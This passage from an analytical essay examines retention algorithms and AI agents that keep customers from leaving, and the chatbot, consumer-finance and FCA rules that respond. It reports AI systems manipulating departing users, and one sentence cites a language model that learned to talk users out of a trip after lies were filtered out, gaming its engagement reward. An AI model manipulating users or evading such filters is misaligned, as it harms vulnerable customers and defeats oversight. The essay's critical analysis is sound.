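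If she answers that she is safe and only meant that she is giving up on a crossword, the app should stop asking unless there is a new sign of danger. If she doesn't answer, it can leave the crisis number on the screen without trying to restart the conversation. If she was cancelling a paid plan, the firm should stop billing her at once so that, unlike Cerebral in the government's account, it gains nothing by asking whether she is safe.

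False alarms are unavoidable. Suppose one goodbye in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, and the app's detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 goodbyes, it would flag 90 from people in danger and 1,998 from people who are safe, so about 96% of the checks would go to people who don't need one. That is tolerable if each check takes five seconds to dismiss, but much less so if each begins a ten-minute conversation.

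A firm that rewards its system for longer conversations would also reward false alarms, because safety checks prolong conversations. The system could learn to treat more and more goodbyes as signs of danger, and each extra check would look responsible on its own. Excluding safety checks from the engagement figures removes that incentive.

### The laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly legislated about crises and disclosure. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.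 Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The California law as enacted has no rule on encouraging engagement or obstructing exit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That requirement addressed a real problem and might have covered the "one more thing" reply, but it was too broad because, read literally, it might also have covered a reminder to finish a useful module.

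New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. The next section, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires services to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. Neither section deals with users leaving. Fox Rothschild says a later New York bill on minors would restrict companions that optimise engagement at the expense of their safety guardrails. The legislature passed it in 2026, but it still needed the governor's approval at that point, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY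 Bill*.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act restricts who may provide therapy but does not regulate how users leave the service.

China has the most direct rules on exit. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article:

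- **Article 8** prohibits excessively catering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also prohibits using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests.
- **Article 10** forbids providers to design a service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction.
- **Article 19** requires a convenient way out. When a user asks to leave, by a button, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct her by continuing the interaction.

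Article 18 adds a reminder about usage time after every two hours of continuous use. The reminder applies to all users, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

A message like "One more thing" would be hard to defend under Article 19. A safety check is harder to judge, because Article 13 requires the provider to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when she shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. The same duty applies when the provider discovers that she is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, which is unusual in a law about chatbots. The articles don't specify how to reconcile stopping promptly with intervening. The natural reading is that the provider should give help and alert the contact without keeping the user in the chat. However, a user hiding her debts from her family could dread a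 call to her emergency contact more than anything else.

In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), law-school dean Chen Liang predicts that the measures will encourage companies to look beyond maximising engagement. The fines alone probably won't achieve that. Where other laws set no penalty, the fines are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct violations, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also order a service to stop operating, which is a stronger threat.

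These laws would do little for customers of money apps or insurers. California's law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, and China's excludes customer service that involves no ongoing emotional interaction. An insurer's retention agent could therefore plead with a departing customer without breaking either law, although general consumer law might still apply. Even for companion apps, Article 19 concerns leaving a conversation, so a provider could close the chat when a user asked and still charge her the following month.

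## Customer inertia and the UK Consumer Duty

A companion app that pleads with users to stay and a lender that hides its cancel button are both actively trying to keep customers, but a firm can also keep some customers by doing nothing. If a man hasn't opened his money app since he changed jobs and has forgotten about the subscription, the firm can collect £6 a month by leaving him alone. An uplift model can even recommend not contacting such customers, because reminding them that they are paying makes them more likely to cancel.

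### Can a firm wrong someone by keeping quiet?

The firm has a reasonable defence because the customer agreed to the price, can cancel at any time, and can see each monthly payment on his bank statement. A bookshop doesn't have to remind customers about novels they haven't finished. Some people also like to keep a service in reserve, and might find repeated questions about whether they still want it intrusive.

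But the bookshop took its customer's money once, whereas the firm behind the money app charges its customer every month for a service it can see he isn't using. Philosophers who think allowing harm is less bad than doing it usually have a bystander in mind, and a firm that collects the money isn't one. Telling the customer would cost the firm almost nothing except the lost fees.

The firm's position is weaker still if it chooses which customers to leave uninformed. Suppose it emails every customer a summary of their use each January. Among 500 people who haven't opened the app for six months, 30% cancel within a month of getting the email, compared with 3% of similar people in a holdout group. The email's uplift is minus 27 percentage points, so the firm loses 135 subscribers, or £810 a month. If the firm then drops such people from the mailing list, it is withholding the information from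 them because they would act on it. A firm that never sent anyone a summary would be less helpful, but it wouldn't be singling out inattentive customers.

Not messaging a customer can also be good for him. A homeowner who gets a message about his premium in a month when money is short may cancel his insurance and then have a pipe burst while he is uninsured. His uplift score could be minus 27 points, the same as that of the man who would save £72 a year by leaving, so the firm needs some other way to find out whether leaving would be good for the customer.

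### How much revenue depends on inertia

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used card replacements to measure what forgetful customers are worth to subscription companies. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the company usually needs the new details before it can charge again, so for that month the default is reversed and a customer who does nothing stops paying. If people cancel far more often in that month than in others, many of them were probably not choosing to stay before.

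The researchers used records from a large US payment card network between 2017 and 2021 to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. Each customer's card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Subscriptions to all ten services fell sharply in the month of the change.

To put a monetary value on that drop, Einav and colleagues modelled why people stay. In their first model, the value a subscriber gets from the service rises and falls over time, and an attentive subscriber cancels as soon as it falls below the price. But in an ordinary month, a subscriber makes an active choice only with probability λ, and otherwise keeps paying. The estimates of λ averaged 0.18 across the ten services and ranged from 0.04 to 0.50.

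If a service permanently stops being worth its price, a subscriber is expected to make (1 − λ)/λ unwanted payments before noticing. At the average λ, that is between four and five payments, or about £27 for an app that charges £6 each time. At the lowest λ, it is 24 payments, or £144.

Einav and colleagues estimate that inattention raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average, with estimates ranging from 14% to more than 200%. At the average, nearly half of a service's revenue would come from inattention. Their second model, in which subscribers notice everything but find it a nuisance to cancel or update a card, gives an average increase of 120%. The card data can't show which model is more accurate. The difference matters because reminders help people who have forgotten, while an easier exit helps people who are put off by the effort. The researchers lean towards inattention but call the evidence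 circumstantial.

They also simulated a remedy that makes customers choose actively every six months. It would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the first model and 48% in the second. That is a large effect for two decisions a year, although a lot of inertia would remain.

The estimates hold the set of subscribers fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, in which fewer people took a newspaper subscription when it renewed automatically. Some customers evidently expect to forget to cancel and so don't sign up, which means the true gain to firms is probably smaller than 87%. Not every customer is glad to have left, either. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months of the study.

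People who are short of money might be either more or less inert than other customers. In an earlier version of the paper, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances, which they treated as a sign of low financial sophistication but which is arguably also a sign of being short of cash. But people who are short of money may watch their balances closely and so be less inert, and the abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions the finding. The finding is little more than a reason for a firm to look at its own customers.

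### How insurers charged for loyalty

Inertia costs customers more when the price rises without their noticing. Existing customers pay a *loyalty penalty* when they are charged more than new customers for the same product. British home and motor insurers created one through *price walking*, raising the price a little at each renewal.

Suppose an insurer charges £160 in the first year for a policy that costs it £200 a year to provide, then £190, £220, £250 and £280. A customer who stays all five years pays £1,100, while one who finds a new £160 deal every year pays £800. Each £30 rise is too small to make most people check a comparison website.

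*Evaluation Paper 25/2* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) recalls the FCA's earlier finding that most insurance firms used complex and opaque techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and factored this into their prices. This is a churn model used to set prices instead of choosing messages. Some firms also made customers phone to stop a policy from renewing automatically.

According to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*, the FCA estimated in its interim findings that about six million customers could have saved around £1.2 billion a year, or £200 each, by paying the average premium for their risk. Mondaq (2019) lists characteristics associated with high prices, including older age, less knowledge of insurance and less sensitivity to price. Automatic renewal mattered a great deal in home insurance but not in motor insurance. There was some evidence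 that potentially vulnerable people paid more for home insurance, but none that they paid more for motor insurance.

### The 2022 ban and its results

Since 1 January 2022, an insurer renewing a home or motor policy has had to offer a price no higher than it would charge an equivalent new customer. It must also let customers turn off automatic renewal, without unnecessary barriers, through at least the same channels they could have used to buy the policy. The automatic renewal rule also covers most other general insurance, but not pet or private health cover.

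The FCA did not ban automatic renewal. This seems wise, because automatic renewal keeps households insured when they forget their renewal date, and the price rule removes most of the reward for exploiting their inertia. The rule stops insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones, but insurers may still charge them less, so a retention system could offer discounts only to people who threaten to leave.

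Chan and colleagues, who work at the FCA, compared prices before and after the change:

| Market | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Existing customers paid £95.38 more | Existing customers paid £49.17 more |
| Motor | New customers paid £20.76 more | New customers paid £109.19 more |

Differences in risk explain the motor figures. Drivers who renew are much lower risk on average than new customers, so they should pay less, but before the ban price walking had largely cancelled out that advantage. A gap remains in home insurance. The FCA investigated firms that reported suspicious patterns and generally found either technical errors or an acceptable explanation, so it doesn't regard the gap as proof that price walking is still widespread.

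A before-and-after comparison would mix the rules' effect on prices with the rise in premiums caused by inflation, so Chan and colleagues estimated what prices would have been without the rules. They found a saving of £6.63 per motor policy, or around £186 million a year across the 28 million policies written in 2024. Their central estimate of the saving over ten years is £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £1.7 billion for home insurance. Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, which may mean there was none or that their method couldn't detect it.

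The FCA was evaluating its own policy, but an outside academic reviewed the paper, and a regulator seeking only to show success would have been unlikely to publish that result for home insurance. The evidence that the ban changed who pays is stronger than the evidence that it made insurance cheaper. Newer customers also left more often than before and long-standing ones less often, as one would expect if fewer people needed to switch just to escape a penalty.

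### Who pays for the new customer's discount?

In the invented example, the insurer loses £40 a year on each customer who switches annually and makes an average of £20 a year on each who stays, so two loyal customers cover the loss on one switcher. Insurers can present this as a benefit. Willis Towers Watson (2020), a consultancy that advises insurers, argued that complex pricing is meant to balance firms' commercial aims with fair outcomes for individual customers. It quoted a judgement that stopping price optimisation completely could weaken competition and leave consumers worse off overall.

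This argument has some merit. A young driver on a tight budget who spends an evening on comparison sites gets a cheap policy, and a comfortable household that doesn't bother to shop around pays for it. The FCA recognised that regular switchers could lose from a ban. New motor customers did pay £111 more on average afterwards, though inflation accounts for an unknown part of the rise.

Whether the arrangement is fair depends on how well off each customer is. If the insurer in the example charged everyone £200, the two loyal customers would each save £20 a year and the switcher would pay £40 more. That would be a good exchange if the loyal customers were pensioners with few savings and the switcher had a large salary, but a bad one if the switcher were the poorest of the three. Given who paid high prices, the insurers' defence is stronger for motor insurance than for home insurance.

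Many customers in both markets didn't know that insurers charged more at renewal to fund discounts for new customers, and those who paid the most were less likely to understand how renewing affected their premium. People can object to funding a stranger's discount without their knowledge, even if the stranger is poorer. The system was also wasteful, because insurers spent heavily on winning customers whom other insurers were trying to win back, and careful customers spent time switching just to keep their premiums from rising.

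The same reasoning applies to the money app. The man's £72 a year may help keep the price at £6 a month for the woman who uses the warnings. If the firm couldn't charge people who had forgotten about the app, it might need to charge her £8. She would then pay what the service costs, and could decide whether it was worth that.

### A duty about outcomes

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is broader than the insurance rules, which cover one practice in two markets. It applies to most financial products that firms sell to ordinary customers. Its central principle is that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for these customers. A lender that sends every required letter can still breach the Duty if it ignores signs that borrowers misunderstand the letters. The Duty doesn't guarantee each customer a good outcome, since people can make bad choices with good information, but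 firms must monitor customers' outcomes, including those of separate groups such as vulnerable customers.

The principle comes with three cross-cutting rules, which apply to everything a firm does, and four outcomes, which apply to particular parts of its business. Two cases show how they might apply to retention. In the first, the money app does not contact the man who never opens it. This case assumes that the Duty covers the app's whole service. In the second, a borrower who is two payments behind owes £600 and asks how much she must pay to close her account. She wants to move the debt to a credit union, at £54 a month for a year. The lender's retention agent offers to replace the loan with a longer one at £40 a month for two years. She would pay £14 a month less, but £960 in total instead of £648.

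The verdicts in the table are estimates, not the FCA's.

| Part of the Duty | What the firm must do | Silence towards the man | The pitch to the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Be honest, deal fairly and openly, and act as customers can reasonably expect | Hard to defend if the firm left him off a mailing because he would have cancelled | A breach if the agent hides the total cost or plays on her panic |
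| Foreseeable harm | Avoid causing harm that it could reasonably have foreseen | The firm can see he pays for nothing, though the sum is small | A breach is likely if its records show that she can't afford £40 either |
| Financial objectives | Enable and support customers to pursue their aims | He joined to control his spending, and the fee now works against that | She has said what she wants, so the agent should help her to do it |
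| Products and services | Design products for a defined group and check that they suit it | A review should ask why so many subscribers never use the app | The lender may not have designed the new loan for people in arrears |
| Price and value | Charge a price that is reasonable for the benefits | Probably fair for active users, doubtful for dormant ones | The extra £312 needs a matching benefit |
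| Consumer understanding | Give people clear information in time to decide | A usage summary would help, and silence does not | She needs both monthly payments and both totals |
| Consumer support | Help customers without putting unreasonable barriers in their way | No barrier, if the cancel button works | The agent must give her the closing figure without making her sit through the pitch |

The borrower's case is easier to judge because the agent has to say something to her, and the FCA can read it. Offering her the longer loan can be acceptable. If £54 a month would make her miss her rent, the extra £312 may be worth paying. But an agent rewarded for keeping her as a customer has little incentive to check whether the loan suits her. Separate FCA rules require lenders to show forbearance to borrowers in arrears, so the agent should suggest lower payments on her existing loan before it tries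 to sell her a new one.

The terms on behavioural biases matter more to the man. A firm breaks the good-faith rule if it manipulates or exploits customers' biases, for example to mislead them or create demand. Inertia is a well-known bias, and the firm profits from his. It is less clear that the firm exploits him if it treats all customers alike and has never considered dormant accounts. Its position is much harder to defend once it uses an uplift model to decide whom not to remind, because his score of minus 27 points is a written prediction that a reminder would make him more likely to leave. The FCA's guidance also accepts that firms can cause harm by omission, so having done nothing is not a complete defence.

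The Consumer Duty's rule on unreasonable barriers protects customers who try to switch, complain, claim or cancel. Firms may not needlessly impose burdens on them, including delay, distress and inconvenience. The rule would apply to a three-screen exit process, but it doesn't help a customer who has never tried to leave. A firm can fully comply with this part of the Duty while charging that customer for years.

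In other respects the Duty improves on the law in the gambling cases, where a company could escape liability because it didn't know about a customer's disorder. Firms have to monitor outcomes for vulnerable customers, so they can't safely avoid finding out who those customers are. But identifying them isn't enough. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, reports that when the FCA asked firms in a July 2026 review how they adapted their products for vulnerable customers, many described how they identified them instead. A retention team could likewise have a very accurate model of who is in distress without adapting its product for those customers.

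Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but a customer who has forgotten a subscription won't complain. The Duty protects that customer only if the firm or the FCA looks for such cases.

### The FCA on digital design and AI

The FCA has applied the Duty to software more through reviews and examples than through new rules. In August 2025 it reviewed the online journeys people follow to take out credit, which it has also studied in experiments on hidden loan details, and it has since turned its attention to AI.

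Sheldon Mills, who helped build the Consumer Duty at the FCA, led a review for the regulator's board on how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. In *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), known as the Mills Review, he warned that extreme personalisation could match products to people's needs but could also bring opaque pricing and "personalised manipulation". He also listed the exploitation of vulnerabilities among the growing risks. A retention agent that builds its appeal from a customer's bank records would be a clear example of this. Mills still judged the existing framework sound. He had a stake in that judgement because he had helped build the Duty, but he reports that the firms and others who responded did not ask for changes either.

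The review also says AI could reduce inertia. Mills lists low switching and the £300 billion held in low-interest accounts among the weaknesses AI could address. A customer's own AI agent could identify an unused subscription, cancel it, and move her insurance every year without being asked again. One in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Mills suggests that if enough people delegate these decisions, the constant movement of money could in theory change how savings and insurance are priced.

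Mills warns that unequal access to good AI could widen gaps in inclusion. For example, people without a good agent could end up paying more. In the invented insurance market, two loyal customers each overpay by £20 a year to fund one switcher's discount. If agents turned half of all customers into switchers and the introductory price stayed the same, each remaining loyal customer would have to overpay by £40 a year. The 2022 rules prevent this in home and motor insurance, but many other products have no such rules.

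The FCA published its guidance for firms, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and testing schemes. Its three main subjects are governance, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The law firm expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's view that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

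On 24 November the FCA added a statement, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on AI agents that act for people. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes it in detail. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and which controls work in real time. An insurer that pays a vendor for every cancellation prevented therefore can't blame the vendor for what the agent said to someone in arrears. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that calling itself a technology provider doesn't remove a vendor's need for authorisation if its software carries out regulated activities.

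The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A firm has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. These checks are sensible when an agent is moving money, but a firm could also use them to delay the cancellation of a £6 subscription. The Duty's rule on unreasonable barriers ought to apply equally whether the customer cancels directly or through an agent.

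The FCA shares responsibility for such agents with other regulators. The CMA issued its own warning about AI agents in March 2026. In October it joined the FCA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom in a statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), came from the DRCF, the forum in which the four regulators coordinate.

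### Do broad duties leave firms guessing?

Firms complain that they can't tell what the Duty requires of a particular AI system. The industry body TheCityUK's response to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, called for clarity on specific uses, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some of its members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where there was evidence of a problem. A committee of MPs had also recommended practical guidance by the end of 2026.

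The FCA replies that detailed rules would not suit a technology that changes this quickly. In *Future evolution of AI technology*, the FCA confirms that it has no plans for extra AI regulations and will rely on frameworks based on principles and outcomes, backed by FCA services that help firms test their systems. The Duty remains unchanged after the Mills Review, though A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* anticipated clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. The October examples are the FCA's main attempt to answer the complaint without writing new rules.

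Insurers and the FCA can both check compliance with the insurance ban by seeing whether a renewal price exceeds the new-customer price, which is why economists could later measure what happened. But the FCA published its final study of the problem in September 2020, and the price rule took effect sixteen months later, for two products. A broad duty can cover a new tactic on the day a bandit algorithm finds it. The precise rule was also expensive to follow. Large firms that volunteered figures reported average ongoing costs of £1.2 million, compared with the £0.7 million the FCA had predicted, although firms with high costs may have been more likely to respond.

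Firms also exaggerate how much they have to guess about what the Duty requires. A lender doesn't need a worked example to know that its agent should tell a borrower in arrears how much she must pay to leave. Firms do have a fair complaint about when they may stay silent. The Duty doesn't specify how many months a subscription may go unused before the firm has to mention it, and a company that wrote to all its dormant customers would lose revenue to a rival that didn't.

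## What a retention system should be forbidden or required to do

The Consumer Duty requires good outcomes, but engineers have to turn that requirement into rules a bandit algorithm can follow. They can limit the goal they give the system, the actions it may take and the data it may use. Managers can limit what staff and vendors earn from its results. A firm needs more than one of these limits because each has gaps.

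### A goal that includes the customer

The money app's bandit picks whichever exit keeps the most customers. A better goal is to keep as many as possible, provided that, in every group, the extra people who stay are better off on average.

Let *n*<sub>g</sub> be the number of people in group *g* who try to cancel. For a retention policy π, let *u*<sub>g</sub>(π) be its uplift over the plain exit. Let *b*<sub>g</sub>(π) be the average net benefit to the extra people it keeps, which is the value of the service to them minus what they pay. The firm's problem is then:

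maximise over π: Σ<sub>g</sub> *n*<sub>g</sub> *u*<sub>g</sub>(π)

subject to: *b*<sub>g</sub>(π) ≥ 0 for every group *g* in which π keeps extra customers

The three-screen exit has an uplift of 25 percentage points among the 200 customers in distress and 5 points among the other 800, so it keeps 90 extra people. Those in distress lose £12 each, while the others gain £2 each. The constraint rules out this exit, however many people it keeps.

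The words "in every group" are important because gains to other customers could outweigh the harm to people in distress. If the service were worth £40 instead of £20 to each of the other customers, the 40 extra stayers among them would gain £880. This exceeds the £600 loss to people in distress, so the three screens would pass a test based on a single average across all customers. Giving everyone the same exit doesn't prevent that loss. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) treats fair actions and fair outcomes as separate aims, and the three screens achieve only the first.

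An average can also hide people who lose within a group. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, considers an institution that maximises the total benefit of a programme but caps the harm it does:

*H*(π) = E[(−τ(*X*))<sub>+</sub> *m*<sub>π</sub>(*X*)] ≤ η

Here τ(*X*) is the programme's average effect on people with characteristics *X*, and *m*<sub>π</sub>(*X*) is 1 if they receive it and 0 if they don't. The plus sign means that only losses count, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. A cap η of zero would be too strict for a retention system, since almost any offer will keep someone who would have been better off leaving. But a low cap would be a useful addition to the group averages.

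The firm can apply the constraint only if it knows which customers are in distress, at least in a sample. Suppose it flags customers with low balances and shows the three screens to everyone else. The screens still retain 15 distressed customers whom the flag misses, and those customers lose on average, so this version fails too.

### What firms have used instead of clicks

Some technology companies have already replaced crude targets, though mostly with longer-term measures of engagement. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that the product is useful.

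Pinterest has gone further in changing what its software learns from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper sessions and for new uses beyond a person's established interests, along with signals of negative engagement. In online experiments, these rewards consistently improved engagement and retention. They may well be better for users than rewarding clicks, but targeting retention is what caused the money app's problem.

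Retention can be a reasonable measure of value when it reflects repeated use. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that someone who keeps returning to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. This argument applies to a customer who opens a money app every week to check her balance, but not to one who never opens it and whose subscription renews automatically.

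Two proposals would put the user's interests first. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) would require platforms' default feeds to serve users' long-term value, judged from surveys and stated preferences as well as behaviour. Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would hold companies behind conversational agents to a *fiduciary duty*, the obligation of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. A firm could still pursue engagement, but only where it didn't conflict with the user's best interests. Erickson argues that this is feasible because law firms and medical practices already do it. The comparison is imperfect because a bandit algorithm, unlike a lawyer, doesn't identify the client it is serving and only records which screen worked.

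### One plain offer, then the exit

A firm can limit the system's actions without first measuring anyone's benefit. Four rules would cover most of the abuses at a cancellation screen:

- The system may not invent a deadline or a shortage.
- It may not suggest that the customer is letting anyone down by leaving.
- It may make one save offer, stating the price, what the plan includes and what happens when any discount ends.
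- If the customer declines or ignores the offer, it must complete the cancellation without another pitch.

A notice that home insurance ends tonight, or a safety check on someone who may be suicidal, should not count towards the limit on save offers.

For companion services, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends designing for healthy endings and for secure, "non-needy" attachment. Chen and Hiniker add that people in loving relationships don't end every conversational turn with a follow-up question. A company could apply that advice by removing the automatic question after a goodbye.

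Lists of banned tactics have a weakness that Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* calls the "gravity well". When a platform rewards engagement, banning one kind of bad behaviour increases the reward for finding a way round the ban. The institute was describing people who post on social media, but Williams and colleagues saw something similar in a language model, which learned to talk users out of a trip when they filtered out lies about the booking.

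A language model has less room to pressure customers if a person writes the save offer and ordinary software displays it once, because the model can't add guilt-inducing language or repeat the offer. The firm gives up offers tailored by the model, but it can still let the model answer customers' questions.

US legislators also have to consider free speech. The FTC's abandoned rule would have made sellers ask permission before trying to persuade a customer not to cancel, and Keller and Heckman's *FTC Announces Final Click-to-Cancel Rule* suggests that this could raise First Amendment problems. Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel Rule* reports the FTC's view that the provision had not struck the right balance between protecting consumers and letting sellers make their case. A one-offer limit would let the firm show its offer without asking, but it would still restrict truthful speech after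 that. A law might be safer if it instead regulated how quickly the firm must complete a cancellation. The First Amendment problem doesn't arise when a firm adopts the limit voluntarily.

### Distress signals for help, never for sales

A third limit would let signs of financial distress trigger help but never a sales message. Deleting the sensitive field from the retention system's data doesn't enforce this, because other records can still indicate distress. Suppose the firm behind the money app deletes the low-balance field but keeps its other bank records. In the past month, 60% of distressed customers and 10% of the others paid an overdraft fee, while 40% and 5% had a payment bounce. If the two events are independent within each group, the share of distressed customers with at least one is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6), or 76%. Among the others it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5%.

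| Data the system uses | Distressed customers it picks out | Others it picks out | Uplift of the three screens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low balance | 140 | 80 | 18 points |
| Overdraft fee or bounced payment | 152 | 116 | 16 points |

The two remaining fields identify more distressed customers than the deleted one did. The uplift is only about 6 points among everyone they don't identify, so an uplift model would still rank distressed customers near the top. In practice the events would overlap, but even if every distressed customer with a bounced payment had also paid an overdraft fee, the two fields would identify 120 of the 200.

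*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) transforms the features a policy uses before the policy is learned. A firm could try to remove traces of distress from its spending data in this way, but it would have to know who was in distress in some sample of customers, and traces could remain in combinations of fields it hadn't checked. A simpler solution at the cancellation screen is to show everyone the same offer, because a system that can't vary what it does can't use anyone's bank records against them.

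The firm also has to decide which offers count as help. A reasonable test is that accepting the offer must not increase the total the customer pays. A free pause, a waived fee or a referral to a debt adviser passes. The longer loan for the borrower in arrears fails because it would cost her £312 more, so a distress signal shouldn't trigger that offer. She could still ask about the loan.

### No pay for each saved cancellation

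Even good rules will be hard to keep if the people who maintain the system profit from weakening them. Sierra can charge for each saved cancellation and in most cases charges nothing if the conversation is unresolved. Suppose the money app's vendor takes 20% of the extra revenue from people who stay. The three screens would then earn it £324 per 1,000 people who try to cancel, while an offer that brought in £114 would earn it less than £23.

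The firm could instead pay the same fee for every request the agent completes, including a cancellation. Sierra already charges for resolved support conversations, so this wouldn't require a new kind of contract. The same rule should apply to staff, whose bonuses could depend on how quickly and accurately they handle requests.

Flat fees don't remove the pressure entirely. A vendor may expect to lose the contract if churn rises, and a manager whose bonus depends on total revenue still gains from each person who gives up trying to cancel. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms publish the metrics they use to judge the product teams behind their recommender systems. The same disclosure for retention teams would expose a bonus scheme that conflicted with the firm's stated rules.

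Erickson would also require an agent to disclose serious conflicts of interest, such as funding from payday lenders when a user asks about business loans. Judging by the experiment with "Sponsored" labels, disclosure would be a weak substitute for changing the contract.

### The money app with a £1 plan

Suppose the money app adopts all four limits. It replaces the three screens with a working cancel button and, beside it, one plain offer of a £1-a-month plan with only the low-balance warnings. This keeps 13% of customers in distress and 14% of the others, while the plain exit keeps 10% of each group. Suppose also that three months of warnings are worth an average of £4 to the extra people who stay in each group.

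| Compared with the plain exit | Three screens | One £1 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra customers not in distress who stay | 40 | 32 |
| Extra customers in distress who stay | 50 | 6 |
| Extra fees over three months | £1,620 | £114 |
| Net gain or loss to customers not in distress | +£80 | +£32 |
| Net gain or loss to customers in distress | −£600 | +£6 |

The offer satisfies the constraint because the extra stayers in both groups gain £1 each on average, though a few will still lose. The £6 gain in the distressed group might come from three people who gain £5 each and three who never read a warning and lose £3 each.

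The firm earns £1,506 less than it did with the three screens. The £114 counts only the extra customers who stay, but after the plain exit, 100 people would have changed their minds and kept paying £6. Each one who takes the £1 plan instead costs the firm £15 over three months, so eight of them would cancel the £114 gain. A firm might reasonably prefer to make no offer.

### Who should bear the cost?

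Replacing the three screens with the £1 offer makes customers in distress £606 better off, the firm £1,506 worse off and the other customers £48 worse off. If serving one more customer costs almost nothing, the combined total falls by £948, because fewer people use a service that most of the others valued. An economist who looked only at this total would keep the three screens.

The answer changes if a pound is worth more than about 2.6 times as much to customers in distress as to everyone else, because the £606 then outweighs the other losses. If a pound's value is inversely proportional to the money someone has, as is usually assumed, it is worth about ten times as much to someone with £60 left for the month as to someone with £600. It is also doubtful that the firm is entitled to fees that people paid because they couldn't face a third screen, as the comparison assumes.

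The firm's owners should therefore bear the loss first, since they received the money. They may pass some of it on to subscribers. If the app has 20,000 subscribers, a price rise of about 8p a month would recover the full £1,506, though people in distress would pay it too.

Protecting one group without taking anything from another can require more money. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) found this in a study of environmental policies. Its fairer policy reduced the benefit to areas with little poverty. The policy that maximised total welfare had a 20% budget, and guaranteeing those areas at least as much benefit as they would have received under it required a budget of at least 30%. In the money app, the equivalent guarantee is cheap because the other customers lose only £48 in total.

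A firm that gives up £1,506 on its own is also at a disadvantage to rivals that keep their three screens. This is the best reason to make some of these limits law instead of leaving them to each firm's conscience.

### What the law already requires

Existing law covers parts of all four limits, but seldom in the form proposed here.

| Limit | Already law in some places | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
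| Objective | UK financial firms must seek good outcomes and avoid foreseeable harm | A test that extra stayers gain on average in every group |
| Actions | Bans on deception cover false deadlines, and some cancellation laws forbid obstruction | A general ban on guilt and a limit of one save offer |
| Data | The EU bans AI that exploits economic vulnerability and causes significant harm | A ban on using distress signals to trigger any sales message |
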